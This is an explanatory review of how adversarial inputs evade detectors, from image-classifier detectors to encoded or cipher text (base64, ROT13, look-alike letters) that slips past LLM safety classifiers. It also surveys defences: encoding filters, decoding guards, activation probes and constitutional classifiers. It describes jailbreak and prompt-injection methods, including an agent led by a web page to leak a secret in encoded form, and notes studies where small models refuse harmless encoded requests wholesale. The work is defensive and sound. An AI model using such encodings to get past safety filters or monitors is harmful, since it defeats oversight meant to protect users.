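Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Few Large Shifts* that an adversarial change tends to grow abruptly at one or two layers of a network. Their detector tries to reconstruct earlier layers' activity from the last layer, and also measures how easily the output changes when the image is slightly transformed. Large errors suggest an attack. When attackers did not know about the detector, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.99% for a standard set of strong attacks. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

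They then attacked the classifier and detector together at a budget of 8/255, with the detector set to flag 5% of harmless images. The system withstood a weighted-sum attack on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. It withstood the orthogonal method on 33.7%, so that method was the weaker attack here. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against applying it blindly. The feature does create a conflict for the attacker. On 99.8% of the images tested, the direction that fools the classifier partly opposed the direction that lowers the reconstruction part of the score. But on most images, the attacker could still do both.

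The same detector did far better with an adversarially trained classifier, where the system withstood the attack on more than 93% of images. This is the most promising recent result, but it needs a harder test. When the attack put the most weight on evading the detector, letting the detector flag 20% of harmless images instead of 5% raised the share of images withstood only from 93.32% to 93.43%. If the detector were stopping many borderline attacks, the stricter threshold should have caught noticeably more. The attack may instead have focused so heavily on evasion that it seldom fooled the classifier.

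Yun and colleagues checked for gradient masking with an attack that uses no gradients, and the system withstood it on 97.6% of images. However, that attack uses only the classifier's output and isn't designed to lower the detector's score, so it can't show whether the detector's gradients mislead an attacker.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second classifier, the verifier, on attacks aimed at both models. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the first classifier's label. With about 5% false positives and a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the verifier missed 51% to 57% of successful attacks, depending on the dataset. Four older detection scores, each attacked directly, missed 97% to 100%.

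The improvement came from training the verifier on attacks aimed at it. Without them, the share of attacks that got past it on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The researchers also identified patterns of internal activity typical of each label and used them to make the training attacks more convincing, but a verifier trained without these patterns did slightly better, letting through 51% on CIFAR-10 instead of 57%. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector, which is consistent with a proof, covered in a later section, that relates classification to detection.

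The verifier's protection also depends on how the attacker measures change. When the limit applied to the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers. This is partly because the test allowed larger changes. Its limit was a distance of 3.0, while changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of at most 1.74.

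Two other detectors from the same researchers have fairly high AUCs under informed attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares an image with 70 general text descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was about 99% against PGD attacks that didn't take the detector into account and 82% when the attack did. Local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUC of 68% in the second test. A detector with an AUC around 80% can still miss most attacks. The verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 79%, and it caught only 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

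The second of these, *GraphRectify* (2026), adapts a detector trained for one classifier to work with another, and reports an average AUC of 88% under attacks on both the classifier and the detector. But the AUC was 84% under a one-step attack and 91% under a 100-step attack, so more steps made the attacks easier to detect. The gradients may have been masked, or the attack's loss may have given too much weight to fooling the classifier, which can't be ruled out because the researchers tried only one weighting. In either case, a better attack would probably lower the average.

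Two further studies conclude that their detectors remain effective, each in a narrower setting. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of queries, because a black-box attacker usually sends many similar images. An adaptive attack still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding substantial noise. This kind of detector can't help against an attacker who prepares the image on a private copy of the model and sends it once.

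*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) concerns AI systems that predict future video frames and use the prediction to choose their actions. Its detector checks whether the predicted frames look normal to the model that produced them. When the attacker also tried to evade this check, the measured corruption of the prediction fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The researchers argue that corrupting a prediction necessarily makes it abnormal, so no attacker can both corrupt it and evade the check. But the test used a single weighted loss, the method that had made four earlier detectors look strong. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who wants a prediction that looks normal but is wrong.

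## How can encoded text pass a detector that catches the plain version?

An attacker who alters an image has to keep the change small, but an attacker who alters text can replace every character, as long as the model the detector protects can still recover the meaning.

### From "hello" to "aGVsbG8="

A computer stores each letter of "hello" as eight bits. Base64 regroups the bits in sixes and writes one of 64 characters for each group, so three letters become four characters:

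| Letters | Bits in groups of six | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| hel | 011010 000110 010101 101100 | aGVs |
| lo | 011011 000110 111100 | bG8= |

The encoder fills up the last group with zeros and adds "=" to complete the block of four.

A filter that searches for "hello" doesn't match its Base64 encoding, "aGVsbG8=". Adding the encoded word to the filter's list hardly helps, because Base64 encodes text in three-character blocks and the result depends on where the word falls among them. For example, "Say hello" becomes "U2F5IGhlbGxv", which does not contain "aGVsbG8".

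A trained classifier fails for another reason. It has learned which tokens tend to occur in forbidden requests, and the encoded text consists of different tokens, mostly short fragments that were rare in its training data. Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test on a detector of AI-written text, which caught every unaltered sample. Swapping 5% of the characters for look-alikes from other alphabets, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples through. Swapping 20% let 41% through, and further swaps made no difference. This is probably because the swaps turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. The detector judged authorship rather than harm, but a safety classifier that works on tokens has the same weakness.

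### Three conditions that must hold together

An encoded request gets an attacker what they want only if all of these are true:

- The detector cannot read the encoded form.
- The model can read it.
- The model acts on the content instead of refusing.

The chance of success is therefore a product:

success rate = share that passes the detector × share of those that the model understands × share of those that it acts on

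If a filter misses every encoded message, but the model correctly decodes only 30% of them and acts on 10% of those it decodes, 3% of attempts work. If any of these three rates is zero, no attempt works.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the first factor for two open detectors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful requests in 19 encoded forms. In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the requests and WildGuard blocked 99, though they also blocked 23 and 45, respectively, of 100 harmless requests on the same topics. They blocked none of the harmful requests in base64, and at most two of 100 in any of the twelve ciphers and standard encodings tested.

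The other two factors depend on the model. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests, in plain text and in six altered forms, and recorded whether each model helped, handled the request safely or misunderstood it. The table compares some results from both studies.

| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 blocks | WildGuard blocks | Small models misunderstand | Small models give harmful help |
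|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98% | 99% | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 92% | 75% | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Invisible characters | 83% | 71% | 0.7% | 17.2% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 65.6% | 0.1% |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different requests and altered them differently. For example, Maddula placed invisible characters before and after the request, while Zhang and colleagues scattered them through it. Even so, the detectors still mostly caught the forms that the small models could read, and most of the models could not read the form that the detectors missed.

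In plain text, 343 of the 1,500 responses gave harmful help. When Maddula sent the same requests to the same models in base64, 299 of the 343 responses showed a misunderstanding, 34 were safe, 10 were unclear and none gave harmful help. Mistral 7B had helped with 91% of the plain requests but misunderstood 97% of the encoded ones. Its responses often included a claim that it had decoded the message, followed by something unrelated, such as a recipe for tomato sauce.

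Gemma 2 9B is a better example of the third condition failing. It misunderstood only 16% of the base64 requests and handled 83% safely. Because a bare refusal counted as safe, it may have failed to read some of the requests it handled safely. But a human checker agreed with only 19 of 29 "misunderstood" labels on the most heavily altered requests, so the models probably read somewhat more than the table suggests.

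A detector can also let a request through even though it represents the harmful content internally. To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless plain requests using a detector's internal activity, then applied it to the encoded versions. With invisible characters, the probe recognised about 8 of 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 passed as safe, and about 7 of 100 for WildGuard. More training on verdicts might help a detector that already represents the content, but it can't help one that has not decoded the text.

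For ciphers, the probe could not show whether Llama Guard 3 had recognised the harmful requests it failed to block. An early analysis suggested that it had recognised 77 of 100 requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, though it blocked none of them. But the language model that Llama Guard 3 was built from could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe had probably reacted to some superficial property of the text.

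### Classes of obfuscation

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this technique *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* and defines it as hiding prompt injections or retrieved content from people, from the filters around a language model or from other means of detection. A prompt injection is text intended to override the instructions a model is meant to follow. The entry lists base64 and the cipher ROT13, along with text in the same colour as its background and instructions in a file's metadata. Background-coloured text hides an instruction mainly from people, since a program that extracts the text still receives the ordinary words.

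The techniques that work on the text itself fall into five broad classes:

| Class | Harmless example | What changes for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | "h3ll0", or "hello" with a Cyrillic "е" | The word looks familiar to a person, but its characters and tokens differ |
| Ciphers and standard encodings | "uryyb" (ROT13), "aGVsbG8=" (base64) | No original word remains until someone reverses the rule |
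| Invisible characters | "hello" with zero-width spaces between the letters | The word looks unchanged on screen but no longer matches, and it splits into other tokens |
| Splitting | "good mor" in one message, "ning" in the next | No single part contains the whole word |
| Other languages | "Ninapenda kujifunza Kiswahili" (Swahili for "I like learning Swahili") | The text is ordinary, but the detector may have seen little of the language |

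The class alone does not predict whether a detector will fail. Full-width letters, which are wide Latin letters made for use alongside Chinese or Japanese characters, are a mild form of substitution. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in them, while WildGuard blocked none. The detectors caught most requests with zero-width characters between the letters, which leave the original letters in order, but none written entirely in a set of invisible characters that mirrors the alphabet.

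Text in another language needs no decoding, so whether a detector catches it depends mostly on the detector's training. According to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a detector for Russian, developers train and test published detectors mainly on English.

All five classes also have innocent uses, so an unusual form is weak evidence of bad intent. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky examples of many techniques with harmless ones, such as a request to decode "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=" ("Hello World") or a question about why a space appears as "%20" in web addresses.

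### Why safety training may not cover encoded text

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why a model might obey an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English. Developers first train a language model on an enormous and varied collection of text, from which it learns skills nobody set out to teach, including reading base64. Safety training later uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples, probably with few or no encoded requests. As a result, the model follows encoded instructions that it never learned to refuse. The researchers called this mismatched generalisation.

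They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety work. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, could seldom understand base64. When it was asked in base64 to answer in base64, 91% of its responses were unclear. The stronger models' ability to read the encoding created a weakness that GPT-3.5 did not have. GPT-4 gave harmful answers in 34% of cases, compared with 3% in plain text, and Claude v1.3 did so in 38%, compared with 0%.

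Encoding only the request was much less effective. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of the 32 requests (9%), compared with one in plain text, and Claude v1.3 gave none. The difference for GPT-4 is too small to establish much. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written of its answer helps determine whether it refuses, and that this works less well when the answer is encoded too.

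"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that making models larger will not solve the problem, because each new skill can open a gap that safety training does not cover. For instance, GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests in ROT13, but the paper suggests that a later model might. The paper also argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode base64 can't identify harmful requests encoded in it, even if it works well on plain English.

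The explanation was a hypothesis about training data the researchers could not inspect, and later work has partly supported and partly complicated it. Evidence from other languages fits it well. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, notes that models can answer in languages with little training data using knowledge learned in others, while good safety data for those languages is hard to obtain. Safety training in several languages cut harmful responses by 10% to 30% in widely used languages, but by less than 10% in the others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

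Mismatched generalisation, in which safety training does not extend to encoded text, is better understood as one way for that training to fail than as a rule about what models will do. If it were a rule, models should refuse less often when a request is encoded. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that four small models refused more than 90% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters, and that one of them refused harmless requests just as often. That model still refused requests in the unfamiliar form but could not tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

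### Detection rates on plain and obfuscated attacks

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, compared seven prompt injection detectors, three they trained themselves and four ready-made. The obfuscated set contains 405 attacks with number-for-letter spelling, look-alike letters or invisible characters. The last column gives the false positive rate on 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, mostly about security or how AI systems work.

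| Detector | Attacks caught, main test | Obfuscated attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained for the study) | about 99% | 98.7% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT (trained for the study) | about 99% | 98.8% | 47.0% |
| Word-frequency model (trained for the study) | about 98% | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |
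| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the published overall scores and false positive rates. The obfuscated attacks come from the main test set, so the first two columns overlap.)

Obfuscation did not lower any detector's detection rate by more than about five percentage points, and three of the four ready-made detectors did better on the obfuscated attacks than on the plain ones. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the study's own three detectors were trained on the same kinds of alteration, so the test does not show how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The obfuscated attacks also include no base64, the encoding that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed completely.

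A larger gap in the test is that every obfuscated prompt is an attack. A detector that flagged anything with odd spelling would score 100%, and the test has no harmless obfuscated prompts that would reveal the mistake. The false positive rates in the table, 1.2% to 5.1% for the three trained detectors, are for harmless prompts that weren't obfuscated.

A separate set did include attacks in base64 and ROT13. DeBERTa-v3 caught 99.9% of the 145 encoded attacks in that set, so a detector can learn to flag encoded attacks of a kind it has seen. However, one language model had reworded many of the attacks in both the training and test data, and Shire and Kim treat the result as an upper limit. The detector may have learned the style of these examples without being able to decode anything.

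The high false positive rates on difficult prompts also suggest that detectors depend on surface features. In the word-frequency model, whose weights are easy to inspect, words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" weigh heavily towards classifying a prompt as an attack. About 23% of the difficult harmless prompts from public collections contained words associated with overriding instructions. Such a detector can flag an honest question about security because of its vocabulary, but would give no weight to the same words encoded in base64.

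According to *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026), models learn to interpret encoded text because legitimate work requires it, such as reading base64 data from another program, but most defences inspect only the characters as they arrive. The defended system in that study was a set of hand-written rules rather than a live language model, so the results show only whether a message gets past a filter, not whether a model would have understood it or acted on it.

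### How this differs from gradient masking

Encoding a message leaves the detector's weights and gradients unchanged, so it does not mask gradients. If the detector wrongly passes the encoded message, that message is an adversarial example for the detector.

Gradient masking and encoding both hide something that a person who knows the method can recover. Dividing the logits by the temperature restores a distilled network's gradients for every image, and decoding base64 restores the message. But the defender has the harder job, because a detector has to determine whether the sender encoded the text at all and, if so, which of many possible encodings they used. The sender's choice is also limited to encodings that the model can decode.

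Gradient masking in the strict sense can reappear if a defender decodes messages before inspecting them. Decoding works in discrete steps, so it has no useful gradient, much like rounding a pixel's brightness. An attack that follows the detector's gradients back through the decoder would fail, and a tester could mistake that failure for robustness.

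## Can defenders detect or undo the encoding?

An encoded request works only if the detector can't read it, the model can, and the model acts on it. Most defences target the first condition. A defender can flag text that looks encoded, decode it before inspecting it, monitor what happens inside the model, or check the model's answer together with the request.

### Flagging text that looks encoded

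A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The usual kind builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in ordinary text, so a common word ends up as a single token. Encoded text contains few familiar sequences, which is why it splits into the short fragments that confuse trained classifiers. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, used this to build a filter that needs only one division:

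characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

Their example is a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, in plain English and in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the two versions compare as follows:

| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 613 | 128 | 4.79 |
| Caesar cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.09 |

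The filter flags any text below a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer, so it passes the plain version and flags the other.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five altered forms: base64, binary, Caesar cipher, reversed text and number-for-letter spelling.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy over all forms | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
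|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is an inference from their results for single encodings. With each tokenizer, four of the five encodings have identical accuracy, which suggests that nearly all the errors were plain prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the error rate was 0.4% across equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, which would mean the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the plain ones. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so the error rate would probably be somewhat higher on new traffic.

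At a false positive rate of 0.8%, a service that receives a million plain messages would flag about 8,000 of them. Encoding has innocent uses, so blocking every flagged message would turn away legitimate users even when the flag was correct. Source code, serial numbers and data files can also break into short tokens, and the study gives no separate false positive rates for them.

Other scripts are a larger problem. Chinese and Arabic texts have so few characters per token that the filter flags them as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English. It splits the three characters of "你好吗" ("How are you?") into six tokens, and each token yields at least one character when decoded separately, so the decoded pieces total at least twice the original length. For English or base64, the total equals the original length.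 The filter can use this difference to recognise and exempt such scripts, but the exemption might also let through encoded Chinese or Arabic, which the researchers did not test.

An attacker can also surround a short encoded passage with ordinary text. At the ratios in the first table, 600 plain characters and 200 encoded ones average 3.62 characters per token, well above the threshold. The filter can instead check a few tokens at a time, and Zychlinski and Kainan show an example with a window of five. They give no false positive rate for this version. A message of 500 tokens contains 496 such windows, so even a low false positive rate per window would add up over the whole message.

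They also compared the filter with perplexity, measured by three small language models. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but combining it with characters per token did. One likely reason perplexity alone fell short is that some encodings are unusual but predictable. Binary text consists only of zeros, ones and spaces, so a model can often guess what comes next. A perplexity filter also has to run a language model, whereas characters per token can be calculated from the token count that the defended model's tokenizer already produces.

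Neither measure helps when the disguise consists of ordinary words, such as an agreed code in which "apples" means "tickets".

### Decoding before inspecting

Normalisation means converting a text to a standard plain form before checking it. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested it on a model's output. A GPT-4o agent held a secret string and had to summarise a web page. The page's author had added instructions to send the secret elsewhere in encoded form. The secret was fake, and the agent's tools only recorded what it tried to send.

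One guard searched outgoing messages for the exact secret. A second guard removed separators and reversed several common encodings before searching. The table shows how often the secret got out in 20 trials per encoding.

| Form of the secret | No guard | Exact match | Normalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
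| With hyphens | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With spaces | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of the above | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 (held out) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar cipher (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of held-out forms | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Exact matching stopped only the plain secret. Normalisation stopped every form that Rahman and Kim had written a decoder for, and none of the forms they had held out. The average of 33.3% is a poor estimate of how many unfamiliar encodings would get through, because the guard did not cause the two zeros included in it. GPT-4o never wrote base32 correctly in ten attempts. It could write the Caesar cipher, but the web page did not get it to do so.

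The defender could add a decoder for ROT13, but attackers can combine encodings. With ten decoders and up to three layers of encoding, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences to try. The target model has to apply every layer correctly, which limits the combinations attackers can use. A language model could serve as a more general decoder, but it would require another model call for each message and would still miss encodings that it can't read.

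Rahman and Kim's guard also had an easier task than most filters, because the exact string to look for was known in advance. A filter for harmful requests has to decode the text and then classify its meaning.

It worked better to check the incoming pages, where the attacker's instruction to encode the secret was in plain English. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, searched these pages for instructions to reveal or encode a secret. It flagged all 30 pages that asked for a held-out encoding, and no clean pages. Rahman and Kim had listed these behaviours in its prompt, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

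Some defenders prefer methods that do not read the message at all. An agent that may send data only to approved addresses can't leak a secret to any other address, however the attacker encodes it, though this also blocks legitimate messages to new addresses. Defenders can also split the agent in two so that the part that reads web pages never holds the secret. On a Llama model, this split stopped all 30 attempts with held-out encodings, and nine of ten summaries of harmless pages were still adequate. Both methods only prevent leaks, so they don't stop a user from asking for forbidden information and receiving it directly.

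### Reading the model's internal activity

A model that encodes or decodes a message must perform that computation somewhere in its network. A probe, a simple classifier of the kind Zhang and colleagues used to study detectors, may detect that computation even if the defender doesn't know the encoding.

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor to detect AI agents following a hidden instruction to encode a credential. For each token the model writes, the probe converts the model's internal activity into a score from 0 to 1. The monitor averages the scores over five tokens at a time and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds 0.307. Of 500 ordinary responses, 98.5% stayed below that threshold.

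The researchers report most results as an AUC, which compares attacks with harmless cases in pairs, as with the image detectors. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless responses score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

In tests with eight encodings, the AUC was between 0.928 and 0.969 across four models. For another result, on Qwen-14B, it was only 0.640. The reason is that Qwen-14B refused most of the malicious instructions. Of 1,266 attempts, only 35 produced an encoded credential, and for those the AUC was 1.000. The others gave the probe no encoding to find, but the calculation still counted them as attacks:

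overall AUC = (35 × 1.000 + 1,231 × a) / 1,266

Here *a* is the AUC for the attempts that produced no encoded credential. If the probe had scored these attempts like harmless responses, *a* would be 0.5 and the overall AUC 0.51. The reported 0.640 implies that *a* was about 0.63, so these attempts scored slightly higher than harmless responses. Nothing leaks when the model refuses, so a low score there is not a security failure. The AUC of 1.000 therefore matters more to a defender, but it rests on only 35 cases.

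MIRAGE handles unfamiliar encodings better than a list of decoders does. When Revankar and colleagues trained the probe on eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth, the average AUC was at least 0.975 for every model. The lowest single AUC was 0.762, when Mistral-7B hid a message by paraphrasing a story. In the same kind of test on Qwen-7B, the probe reached 0.997, while a classifier that ran the finished text through the same model reached 0.903. The perplexity of the output was almost useless, with an AUC of 0.518.

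The probe detects the act of encoding, which is often harmless. It flagged none of the 1,489 harmless responses to general prompts, but on 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, its false positive rate was 0% for Qwen-7B, 18.8% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Phi-3.5. Adding 200 explanations of encodings to the examples used to set Mistral's threshold brought that model's rate below 5%. The 0% for Qwen-7B is doubtful because, in a smaller test, harmless explanations of encodings and writing exercises with fixed constraints scored 0.72 and 0.76 on average, far above that model's threshold.

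An agent can also use a tool to do the encoding, which leaves little for the probe to detect. In 81 attacks on a Qwen-7B agent, the probe caught 31, the model refused 27, and 23 got past the probe because the agent had used a tool. The researchers added a second reading, taken just before the model starts its reply, which caught 19 of those 23. Together, the two readings reached an AUC of 0.918.

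In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) applied probes to a different danger. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). A customer could use this to teach the model a private cipher and then exchange forbidden content in that cipher. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on several ciphers and compared four ways of catching harmful messages. The table shows detection rates for three ciphers left out of the probe's training data.

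| Monitor | Letter substitution with a new key | Words hidden in verse | Polybius square |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude, told to watch for ciphers | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The verse cipher hides each word in an innocent line of poetry, so a filter based on characters per token would probably miss it too. Only the Polybius square, which replaces letters with grid coordinates, came from a cipher family missing from the training data, and it is still a simple substitution.

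Youstra and colleagues conclude that the probe recognises harm independently of the cipher. Their test can't establish this because, as in Shire and Kim's test of injection detectors, every disguised message was harmful. They also found that a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, and that adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly. One would expect this if the probe had learned to treat ciphertext itself as a sign of harm. The probe made almost no mistakes on harmless plain text, but its false positive rate on harmless enciphered messages is unknown.

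A probe takes little compute to run but needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that only rents a model through an online service usually can't add one. Whether a probe can resist attackers who know about it is a more serious question, and Youstra and colleagues did not test this. Revankar and colleagues ran 120 trials with prompts designed to evade MIRAGE. No trial both avoided an alarm and produced a readable encoded credential, but they left larger searches and attacks during training for later work. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed that similar probes can fail when attackers target them directly, though some designs resist better than others.

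### Checking the answer as well as the request

A defender who misses a harmful request can still block the harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a system that can do this in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, to teach the classifiers to recognise the same content in many forms.

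One classifier checks the request and has also learned to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. The other checks the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

In a contest, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded. On a sample of the contest's prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the prototype with both classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

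An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks, which included disguises missing from the training data, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The trained classifiers therefore handled new disguises better than Rahman and Kim's fixed decoders, though the attacks included many methods besides encoding.

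Ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier were still among the most successful methods when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

The output classifier also checked the answer without the request, so a code agreed in the request, such as "apples" for "tickets", could get past it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer in the context of the request. This increased the computation the safeguards needed by half, so they added first stages that use less computation, check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

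Human testers attacked each system to find serious weaknesses. An attack counted as one if, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Cost relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
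| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers found 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts against the three newer systems, less than half the rate for the old design. This supports checking the request and answer together, although the systems guarded different models and the contest rules changed. The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system had been no better than the one before it, testers would still have found one weakness or none about half the time.

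Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. Compared with the old design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Most of the saving in computation comes from the probe, which reuses activity the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per token than even a small separate language model. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined score leads to a refusal in roughly one in 110 of those cases. A first stage can therefore make many mistakes without users noticing. A characters-per-token filter might also be more useful as a first stage than as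 a reason to block a message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a language model handles only the cases that fall between two thresholds.

The probe may also help with encodings that the classifier can't decode. The classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it protects, so the larger model may be able to decode ciphers that the classifier can't. The probe uses the larger model's own activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's, and that combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either alone. They did not report separate results for encoded attacks.

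No tester had found a universal jailbreak for the final system when Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026. Experts outside the contest had found some for the system with two classifiers, with automated tools and considerable effort.

Even a successful disguise can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, using a set of difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

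## How well do encoded attacks work when the tests have proper controls?

Most tests of encoded attacks send a model only harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A model that refused everything in that encoding would get a perfect score, and detectors tested only on disguised attacks have the same problem. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues added harmless requests in the same encoding. Of the eleven papers they read on attacks that rewrite a request, only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), gave a false positive rate for harmless requests rewritten in the same way.

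### Six cells and the harm gap

The study used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Every model received both kinds in three forms, which makes six cells:

- plain text
- the attack template, which announces that the request is encoded, followed by the request in plain text
- the same template followed by the encoded request

The main encoding replaces 21 upper- and lower-case Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each reply was a refusal. The results give the harm gap:

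harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

The table shows refusal rates for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the harm gap in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
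| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

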